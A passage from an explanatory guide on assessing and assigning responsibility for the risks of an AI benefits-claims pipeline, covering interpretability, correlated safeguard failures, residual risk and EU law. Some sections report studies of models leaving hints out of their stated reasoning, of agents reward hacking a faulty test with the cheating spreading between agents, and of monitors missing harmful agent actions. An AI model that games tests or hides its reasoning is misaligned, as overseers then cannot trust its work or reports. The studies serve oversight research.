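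An agency that buys access to a model through an API has neither the training data nor the model's internal values, so it cannot use these methods unless the provider runs them. Attribution is more practical for data that the agency supplied itself. If it had fine-tuned the model on old claims, it could look for the refusals estimated to have the most harmful influence and have caseworkers relabel those first. To test the estimate directly, it could then retrain the model without those refusals and replay the logged claims. Attribution cannot prove that a label is wrong, because a correct but unusual example can also have a large influence.

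### What interpretability can show

An agency that has to explain a decision usually wants to know which facts in the file led to it. Staff can test this without access to the model's internals by editing the file and running the model again. If they delete a £200 birthday transfer from the bank statement and the recorded income falls by £200, the model was counting the transfer as income.

Deleting one input at a time can miss a dependency when two inputs would each be enough. If a payslip and a bank statement both show the same wages, deleting either one alone changes nothing, even though the decision depends on the wages. Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging an input's effect over every combination of the others. A file with 20 entries has over a million combinations, so software normally tests a sample of them. Many of the files created this way would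 look nothing like a real claim, and the model may produce odd results on them.

Asking the model for its reasons is quicker but much less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. That model is now old and the questions were artificial, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems. It is still a good reason not to accept a model's written explanation as a record of why a claim failed.

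Other methods examine the model's internal activity. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used this activity to predict which instruction a model would follow. They also changed the result by altering the activity, which is stronger evidence of cause than prediction alone. Anthropic researchers went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing chains of internal steps from a prompt to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they were studying a simplified replacement for parts of the model.

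These results are too limited to support an explanation in a refusal letter. A provider can inspect its model's internal values, and an agency can do the same if the model is open-weight. Either can use the results to form a hypothesis, such as that the model treats any regular transfer as wages. Staff can then edit the transfers in some logged claims and see whether the recorded income changes.

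### Faults that appear only in combination

Parts of an AI system that pass their own tests can still fail together. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" to describe how these parts build on one another's effects. They imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined messages as a crisis, the company's server supplies a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply based on the plan. A moment of ordinary stress ends in a formal report, even though each part did roughly what its designers wanted.

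Neumann and Singh argue that current audits tend to miss cascading effects. Audits of a model usually leave out the software around it. Audits of a finished application may detect a bad result but cannot determine which parts combined to produce it. Some combinations also arise only while the system is running, for instance when an AI agent chooses its own tools. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm.

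The claims pipeline could have a similar fault. Under the current prompt, the model must check the agency's payment records whenever a claimant's documents do not show whether a partner already receives the benefit. This happens in 400 claims a month, and in 30 of them the partner does receive it and the claim meets every other condition. The agency has followed the earlier advice to hold any claim that produces an error in the policy engine. Staff are now considering two changes: a shorter prompt that omits the check, and a simpler rule that treats a blank entry as "no payment to partner".

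| Version | Claims held | Additional wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt and rule | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter prompt only | 400 | 0 |
| Tidier rule only | 0 | 0 |
| Both changes | 0 | 30 |

Neither change causes a wrong payment by itself. The shorter prompt leaves 400 entries blank, but the engine holds those claims. The tidier rule has no effect while the model fills in every entry. With both changes, the engine approves every claim with a blank entry that meets the other conditions, including the 30 it should refuse. An engineer might well adopt the tidier rule to clear the 400 held claims.

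Changing one part at a time can also make a useful safeguard look worthless. If a line in the prompt and a rule in the engine prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone changes no decisions, so staff who test them separately might delete both.

The agency could test every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. With five parts and two versions of each, changing one part at a time takes six configurations, including the original, while testing every combination takes 32. If the agency ran 500 claims three times in each configuration, the single changes would take 9,000 runs and the full set 48,000. At an assumed 5p per run, the full set would cost £2,400. If ten decisions changed in each of the 31 alternative configurations, caseworkers would need about 78 hours to read them. With ten parts there are 1,024 combinations, and the reading would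 take over 2,500 hours.

Software testers reduce this work by choosing configurations so that every pair of versions appears together at least once. Six configurations are enough for five parts with two versions each, and also for ten. This method would have exposed the fault in the partner rule, provided the sample included some of the 30 claims. It can miss faults that appear only when three particular versions are combined. When a configuration does badly, staff have to undo its changes one at a time to find the pair responsible.

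The dependency map can help staff choose what else to test. The prompt and the partner rule both involve the same entry in the claim record, which is a good reason to test them together even if different teams maintain them. Staff cannot do this for parts they do not control, and the provider normally tests its model without the agency's prompt. If the provider will run the agency's test claims on each new version before release, the tests can reveal some of these combinations before they affect a claimant.

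## Estimating the risk that remains

With a dependency map and the results of its replays, the agency knows which parts can make its decisions wrong. It still has to estimate how many people will be harmed despite every safeguard, and decide whether that number is acceptable.

### Definitions and the law

In safety standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after controls. Europe's draft standard, available as iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, takes these definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. It defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

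Estimating a risk is therefore a separate job from deciding whether to accept it. Better evidence can correct an estimate, but no measurement can establish that 120 wrong refusals a month are tolerable. A team that wants to launch a pipeline also has a reason to underestimate its risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a code for general-purpose models that separates owning a risk from overseeing, monitoring and providing assurance about it. The agency could likewise assign the estimate to people who don't need the pipeline approved.

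*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to estimate the systems' risks and reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could therefore comply while a deployer's own faulty guidance kept causing wrong refusals.

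These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

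One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared. The draft on risk management went out for comment in May, and the German consultation, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed on 11 November. The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. Under exceptional measures reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the standards bodies can publish a draft without a final vote if it was approved in the consultation-stage vote. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the European Ombudsman asks for more openness in this work. The finished standard is unlikely to define an acceptable level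 of risk, because the draft specifies none and instead requires providers to set objective criteria.

### Why failure rates do not multiply

If caseworkers catch half of the pipeline's 180 wrong refusals, 90 remain. (To keep the arithmetic simple, caseworkers in this section never overturn a correct refusal.) This estimate assumes that they are equally good at catching every kind of error. Suppose instead that 60 of the 180 come from a mistake in the income guidance, which counts a disability payment that the law excludes. Policy staff copied the mistake into the system prompt, and caseworkers learned the rule from the same guidance, so they confirm all 60. If they catch half of the other 120, then 60 + 60 = 120 wrong refusals remain.

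This is a common-cause failure. The caseworkers' real catch rate is one third, but the usual test, in which staff plant refusals with known errors, would not detect the failure. Staff can plant only errors they recognise, and nobody at the agency thinks that counting the disability payment is an error.

The estimate becomes less accurate as the agency adds reviewers. Two caseworkers who each miss half of the errors independently will together miss a quarter of them. Multiplying the rates works for the 120 ordinary errors but not for the 60 that every caseworker would confirm.

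| Caseworkers reading each refusal | Wrong refusals expected if all failures are independent | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 23 | 75 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 60 |

Reliability engineers often describe this problem with a beta factor, the share of one safeguard's failures whose cause would also defeat the others. One caseworker misses 120 wrong refusals, 60 of them because of the guidance, so the beta factor is 0.5.

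Failures can also coincide without a shared mistake, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the 120 ordinary errors are in simple files, where a caseworker catches 90% of them, and half are in complicated files, where a caseworker catches 10%. One caseworker catches half of the errors overall. Two caseworkers working separately would miss about 49, compared with the 30 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in software in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and in a million tests the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

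The guidance could also distort the starting figure of 180, just as its omission of lodgers' rent kept the test claims from revealing wrong approvals. Staff who check refusals against the guidance would count only 120 as wrong, so the agency would report that 60 wrong refusals remain after review, half the true number.

### Evidence that AI safeguards fail together

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they failed independently, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases.

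Language models' errors are far from independent, even when different companies make the models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If the agency upgraded both its main model and its model judge, it might have fewer errors overall, but the remaining ones could be harder for the judge to catch.

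How often two models are wrong about the same case matters more to the agency than which wrong answer they choose. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

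Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here, *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

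People disagreed on many of the items, so the "right" answer was sometimes only the most popular one. But the panel was worth just 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models are now out of date, and the exact figure will differ for newer ones.

Kohli's panel was hardly better than its best member, but *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel checking product labels for online shops outperformed every individual judge. It did so even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. A panel can therefore be worth using, as long as nobody treats 21 matching verdicts as 21 separate pieces of evidence. High correlations can also make the problem look worse than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, but some of that correlation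 is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

Safeguards that work in different ways may be less likely to miss the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested coded rules and model judges on 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard ought to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. Only 1.3% got past both a set of coded rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The advantage of combining rules with a judge was smaller on another collection of actions, where every safeguard missed most cases.

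Yang's rules read the proposed action directly, whereas the claims pipeline's policy engine reads only the model's record. The comparison with payroll data would therefore be a more independent check. Making a safeguard more accurate may not reduce residual risk. When Yang added rules for cloud software, the rule set's miss rate fell by 20%, but a panel of three judges would already have blocked everything the new rules blocked.

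### Cheating that spreads between agents

Multiplying rates also assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. This can be false when AI agents see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which the instructions prohibited. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

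Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, where nearly all cheats were marked as rejected. Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway, because small differences in the instructions had large effects. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Still, a reviewer that catches 99% of cheats is not enough to keep cheating rare, and multiplying an old cheating rate by the reviewer's miss rate could badly underestimate the risk.

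In networks of 256 agents where nobody marked submissions as accepted or rejected, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after one planted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

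The claims pipeline starts fresh with each claim, so an error cannot spread this way. If the agency later let a team of agents share notes on earlier claims, it would have to test the whole team together, because tests of a single agent could miss the problem.

### What an error-free trial shows

Suppose that staff check a random sample of approvals and find no errors. If a share *p* of all approvals is wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

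(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

An error-free sample of 300 approvals gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, or about 89 wrong approvals a month. An error-free sample of 100 gives a bound of 3%, or about 268. The pipeline makes 100 wrong approvals a month, and at that rate about one in three samples of 100 would contain no errors. The bound means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples that size would be error-free. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

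Demonstrating a very low error rate takes a lot of work. To support a claim of at most one error in 1,000, the agency would need 3,000 error-free cases, or 750 hours of checking at 15 minutes each. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

The rule also assumes, among other things, that the cases are independent. If 300 approvals involve only 30 employers, and the model reads each employer's payslips either always correctly or always incorrectly, the agency effectively has 30 independent cases and a bound of about 10%.

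The sample must also resemble the cases that the pipeline will handle later. Yang's coded rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked in one collection, after developers had added rules for cases which that collection exposed. They missed 52.9% in another collection, drawn from areas that the rules did not target. People who learn what a pipeline overlooks can deliberately send it more of those cases.

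An audit's results hold only while the pipeline stays the same, which is one reason audits expire. In 50 of 112 batches for one of the judges, Yang received a different version of the model than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, only a log of which model had answered each call revealed the substitution. Retesting on claims that staff have already used to fix the pipeline also does not count as a new trial.

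Finally, the people checking must recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The bound is also much looser for a small group. A random sample of 300 eligible claims would include about 15 from people who are paid irregularly. Even if the pipeline decided all 15 correctly, it could still be wrongly refusing nearly one in five people in that group.

### Severity and faults without numbers

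The pipeline's residual errors are 120 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals a month, but these counts don't measure how much harm each error does. If the benefit is £400 a month, claimants lose £48,000 and the state loses £40,000. The sums are similar, but someone who is refused £400 may be unable to pay the rent. A claimant who wins an appeal after three weeks suffers less than one who gives up. Wrong approvals can hurt claimants too, if the agency later demands the money back.

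The draft European standard defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and is not meant for managing risks to organisations. A provider that followed it could leave most of the state's £40,000 out of its estimate, so the agency would have to count that loss itself. The standard treats interference with a right as harm even if the person loses nothing. People who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, and Article 9 requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm such groups. The agency should therefore report which groups the errors affect and how long the harm lasts, alongside its separate counts of the two kinds of error.

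Some faults have no usable probability. The agency may have no idea whether the provider's training data contains wrong labels about disability payments, or whether a court will reject its definition of a household. An invented probability of 5% would look like a measurement, so it is better to record the fault as unknown and calculate what would happen if it were real. For example, if *s* of the 180 wrong refusals come from a mistake that caseworkers share, 90 + *s*/2 will remain after review. When *s* is unknown, the estimate should be a range from 90 to 180.

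### The weaknesses of risk matrices

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, which gives each risk a score for likelihood and another for impact. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), both scores run from 1 to 5, and teams multiply them. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, and a likelihood of 5 means a probability above 80%. For financial losses, an impact of 1 means less than £10,000 and 5 means more than £1 million.

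The likelihood score for the same fault depends on how staff word the risk. If they describe it as the chance that the pipeline will wrongly refuse a particular eligible claimant, the likelihood is 2%, which scores 1. If they describe it as the chance that the pipeline will wrongly refuse at least one person this month, the likelihood is close to 100%, which scores 5.

Multiplying the scores can also put risks in the wrong order. A 90% chance of losing £20,000 scores 5 × 2 = 10, and its expected cost is £18,000. A 4% chance of losing £10 million scores only 1 × 5 = 5, although its expected cost is £400,000. At the top of the scale, very different harms receive the same score. The toolkit treats any delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service as catastrophic, so a two-day delay and a year without benefits both score 5. Because teams score each risk separately, the matrix doesn't show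 that one document could defeat several safeguards.

Another problem, according to Murphy and Matthews (2026) in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, is that the scores rely on subjective judgement, and teams have an incentive to choose low ones because a high score can delay a launch or require more spending. They propose replacing broad guesses with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how often bias incidents have occurred. These are easier to check, although someone still has to choose and weight them. The UK toolkit is presented as a starting point, and a matrix can be useful for deciding which risks to study first, but it is a poor basis for deciding which to accept.

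### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, along with any reasons to doubt it. Engineers have long used such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. Suppose the agency's main claim is that no more than 90 eligible people a month are wrongly refused.

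| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline wrongly refuses about 120 eligible claims before review | Staff rechecked 500 refusals and found 56 errors | Staff used the income guidance to decide what was an error |
| Caseworkers catch half of the wrong refusals | They caught 60 of 120 planted errors | Staff can plant only errors they recognise |
| The income guidance matches the law | None | One officer wrote it years ago |
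| The pipeline has not changed since the tests | Version logs and weekly test claims | The provider can make changes that the logs do not record |

The two measurements suggest that 60 wrong refusals remain, well below 90. But both depend on the income guidance, and the agency has no evidence that the guidance is correct. Having a lawyer compare it with the statute would therefore improve the estimate more than rechecking another 500 refusals, a conclusion the agency would not have reached with a risk matrix.

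An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that work on the aircraft's safety case suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. To avoid this, the agency could pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument and require managers to answer each objection in writing.

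### Tests of acceptability

British safety law often requires organisations to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a lawyer would charge £4,000 to compare the income guidance with the statute. Correcting the mistake would prevent 60 wrong refusals a month, so the agency would plainly have to pay for the comparison.

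The case for adding a second caseworker is less clear. After the correction, 60 wrong refusals would remain among 960 refusals. Reading them all would take a second caseworker 240 hours a month, which would cost £7,200 at £30 an hour. If the caseworker caught half of the errors, each one caught would cost £240, less than one month's benefit. But if most of the remaining errors were in complicated files, as in the earlier example, the caseworker would catch only about 11 of them, at roughly £650 each. The agency therefore needs to know how often its reviewers miss the same errors before it can decide whether a second review is reasonable.

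Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible, and does not mention cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's original approach to deciding which risks are acceptable was unworkable, and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit comparisons. The final text limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, but still gives no method for weighing costs when judging the risks that remain.

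Another test is whether the pipeline is no worse than the human process it replaced. Suppose caseworkers working alone would refuse 150 eligible claims and approve 60 ineligible ones. If the pipeline makes 120 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals, it is better for claimants and worse for the state, so the comparison alone does not settle the question. Passing this test may not mean much if the old process was poor.

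Comparing averages also overlooks that automation can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews if the firms had ranked them at random, compared with about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged had few other chances.

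The simplest test is a fixed limit, such as wrongly refusing no more than 1% of eligible claimants (90 a month). An agency that assumed failures were independent would estimate exactly 90 and pass, although the true number is 120. To allow for uncertainty, it should compare the limit with the upper end of its estimate. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient limit after seeing the results. But any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and it gives an organisation that meets it no further reason to improve.

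General statements about risk appetite are much less useful than a number. In the UK toolkit, a department that is "averse" to fairness risks accepts no AI projects that may affect people's rights, which would rule out every benefits pipeline. A "cautious" department accepts projects with "little chance" of a significant effect on rights if the benefits outweigh the risk. Two managers could easily disagree about whether that allows 120 wrong refusals a month.

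Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines two of these tests. It normally treats risks above a certain level as unacceptable whatever their benefits, and expects organisations to reduce lower risks as far as reasonably practicable. This approach would suit the claims agency, which could set a ceiling for each kind of error and each vulnerable group before testing begins, then keep making improvements that are worth their cost. It should still compare the ceilings with the human process, because it would need a very good justification for allowing more wrong refusals than caseworkers used to make.

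### When to reopen an estimate

The agency should revise its estimate whenever any part of the dependency map changes, including the guidance, the law and the number of files that caseworkers must read each day. It should also revise the estimate when the mix of applicants changes, even if the pipeline stays the same. Article 9 requires regular review throughout a system's life, including an evaluation of risks identified from data collected after release. The UK toolkit suggests reassessing risks after trial releases and when the underlying model is updated.

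Managers can also choose numerical triggers in advance, so that they don't decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it. If caseworkers usually catch half of the 20 errors that staff plant each month, they will catch five or fewer by chance in only about 2% of months, so a result that low would be a good reason to investigate.

A single case can be enough reason to recalculate the residual risk. If one claimant wins an appeal because the law excludes a disability payment, the monthly figures will hardly change, but the agency will have learned that its guidance is wrong. The dependency map will show that the prompt, the test answers and the caseworkers' training all rely on that guidance. The agency should then search its past refusals for the same payment, reopen those claims and calculate the risk again.

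## Assigning responsibility for each dependency

After the successful appeal over the disability payment, the agency can correct its income guidance in a day, but deciding who was responsible for the mistake takes longer, because "responsible" can mean several things. The policy officer who wrote the guidance, and who may have retired years ago, caused the mistake, as did the staff who copied the guidance into the system prompt. The head of benefits policy may have had a duty to prevent it. The agency has to explain the refusal to the claimant and pay the arrears. One person or organisation can hold all of these roles, but here they are divided.

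An organisation can find the cause of a failure only after it happens, but it can decide in advance who must prevent each kind of failure, who must explain it and who must pay. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats accountability in this forward-looking way, as a duty to answer to a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences. For a benefits agency, the forum might be a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee.

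### Why blame is hard to place

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four for machine learning.

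Thompson held officials responsible for what they personally did or could have prevented, however many others took part. If two people approved the agency's prompt and neither compared it with the law, each is fully at fault for that failure. But this reasoning works only if checking was somebody's job. The agency gave nobody the job of comparing the income guidance with the statute, so the fault lies with whoever divided up the work.

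The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that would exist even with a single developer. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that when a machine learns its behaviour from data, nobody may have enough control over some of its actions to be fairly blamed for them.

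The main reply is that someone chose to use the machine knowing that it was unpredictable. The agency cannot foresee which payslip the model will misread, but it knows that the model will misread some. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about negligence law, where it is enough that a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the Dutch tax authority used an argument like Matthias's after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, saying that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this because an organisation that deploys a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. A gap in responsibility may remain where nobody had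 reason to expect even the general kind of error. The claimant still needs the money in such a case, which is a good reason to decide who pays without first finding someone to blame.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators thought a valve was closed, partly because a control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it, but they still received much of the blame. A caseworker who approves a refusal after seeing only the model's finished record is in a similar position.

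Automation doesn't excuse every operator, however. A caseworker neglects their duty if they have the bank statement, enough time to read it and the authority to reverse the refusal, but never open the file. To decide whether a caseworker is excused, an investigator can ask what the caseworker could see, how long they had and what would have happened if they had disagreed. If the daily target penalised caseworkers for reversing refusals, the manager who set it shares the fault.

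### What each party can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, describe AI systems as the joint product of many organisations linked by flows of data. Each organisation can usually see only a few steps along the chain, and the paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". The claims agency knows the software firm that packages its model. The firm knows the model's provider, and the provider knows which company labelled its training data. The agency may never have heard of the labelling company, whose staff do not know that their work affects anyone's benefits.

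Neumann and colleagues apply this idea to the layers of system prompts and see the problem as structural as well as technical. A better tool for documenting prompts would not help the agency much if the software firm had no reason to share its prompt.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation does not learn of a risk in a system it uses: suppliers keep the risk confidential, suppliers do not know about it themselves, or it arises only when several suppliers' products work together. A contract can deal with confidentiality, but suppliers cannot disclose risks they have not discovered. Finding those risks requires testing the assembled pipeline, and the agency is usually the only party that has all of it running in one place.

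### Allocating duties by four factors

Reed and colleagues propose dividing duties according to how much each party contributes to a risk, knows about it, controls it and can prevent it. The organisation that uses the system would still bear the main responsibility, because it governs the setting in which the AI acts. The proposal concerns AI agents in regulated industries, and they have not tested it on worked cases. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

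Suppose the provider's labelling contractor marked student loans as wages, and this causes 20 of the agency's 180 wrong refusals each month. The contractor and the provider contributed the error, and only the provider can audit the labels or retrain the model. At first, all four factors weigh against holding the agency responsible. In March, caseworkers rechecking a sample notice the pattern. The agency now knows about the fault and can send every claim with a student loan to a caseworker. It is then the party best placed to prevent those 20 refusals, although the provider should still repair the fault it caused.

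**A changed prompt.** Suppose the software firm adds an instruction to keep records brief, and the model starts to leave out second jobs. The firm knows it changed the prompt but not how the change affected benefit claims. The agency can see that records have become less accurate but not why. The firm can withdraw the instruction, and the agency can pause the pipeline. The proposal does not rank the four factors, so it does not determine how to divide the blame. It does identify two duties that would have prevented most of the harm. The firm should give notice of changes, and the agency should run its test claims before accepting a change.

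Suppose agency engineers use a language model to turn the benefits manual into code, and the code omits the exception that lets some disabled claimants qualify at a higher income. The model's provider contributed to the error in a sense, but it never saw the manual. The agency can read both the manual and the code, test one against the other and correct the rule the same day. Nearly every consideration favors making the agency responsible. Within the agency, engineers and policy staff should approve the translation jointly, as they do with changes to the prompt.

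The proposal is clearest when one organisation holds all the relevant facts, but that is when an agency least needs help. Its most worrying feature is how much responsibility depends on what a party knows. Reed and colleagues themselves warn that regulation can reward ignorance, because an organisation that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. In the student-loan case, the agency acquired a duty only because its staff checked. To avoid punishing agencies for checking, "knowledge" should include whatever a party could have found out with reasonable effort.

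### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role instead. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. The provider must also give deployers instructions for use. Under Article 26, deployers must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data they control, keep logs and monitor how the system works. Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties to take care, not guarantees of a result. The exception is the duty to suspend the system if the deployer has reason to think it may present a risk. For benefit systems, these duties start in December 2027.

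The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must provide the explanation but may not have the facts to do so. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that organisations often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. An agency with only those logs could tell a claimant little more than that the model recorded an income of £1,250.

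A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition matters most for anyone who builds on a general-purpose language model. If the invented agency were in the EU, it would probably count as a provider, because it prompted a general-purpose model to assess benefit claims. It would then have to meet the provider duties, including those that depend on facts about training data it has never seen.

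In that situation, the original supplier must share the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The agency should look for such a clause before it starts writing its prompt. Separate rules require suppliers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them, but Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic. A supplier can document known biases in its data but may be unable to say how they will affect a particular bank's customers or a particular agency's claimants.

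It is less clear when an edit to a prompt becomes a substantial modification. The Act's definition covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital whose engineers keep adjusting a triage system without the provider's oversight. The provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a new assessment. Ferrario suggests treating a system as the same only if it keeps its function, its documented commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and its performance against them.

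On this test, correcting a spelling mistake in the agency's prompt would not create a new system, but an edit that cut accuracy from 97.2% to 94.2% could, unless the documentation had allowed for such a fall. Ferrario's test is a philosophical proposal that regulators have not adopted, but it is useful in practice. An agency that writes down in advance which changes it expects, and how much accuracy it will tolerate losing, will find it much easier to argue later about whether a change created a new system.

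The Act may not cover a standalone policy engine, because its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Colorado's 900 incorrect rules could therefore have fallen outside the Act. An agency should not use this legal definition to decide which dependencies need an owner.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act has few rules on who compensates an injured person, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers this. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by its own later update. An organisation that substantially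 modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable in the manufacturer's place.

Under the directive, a court can also order the company to disclose evidence if an injured person has a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This would help someone harmed by a model whose training data is secret.

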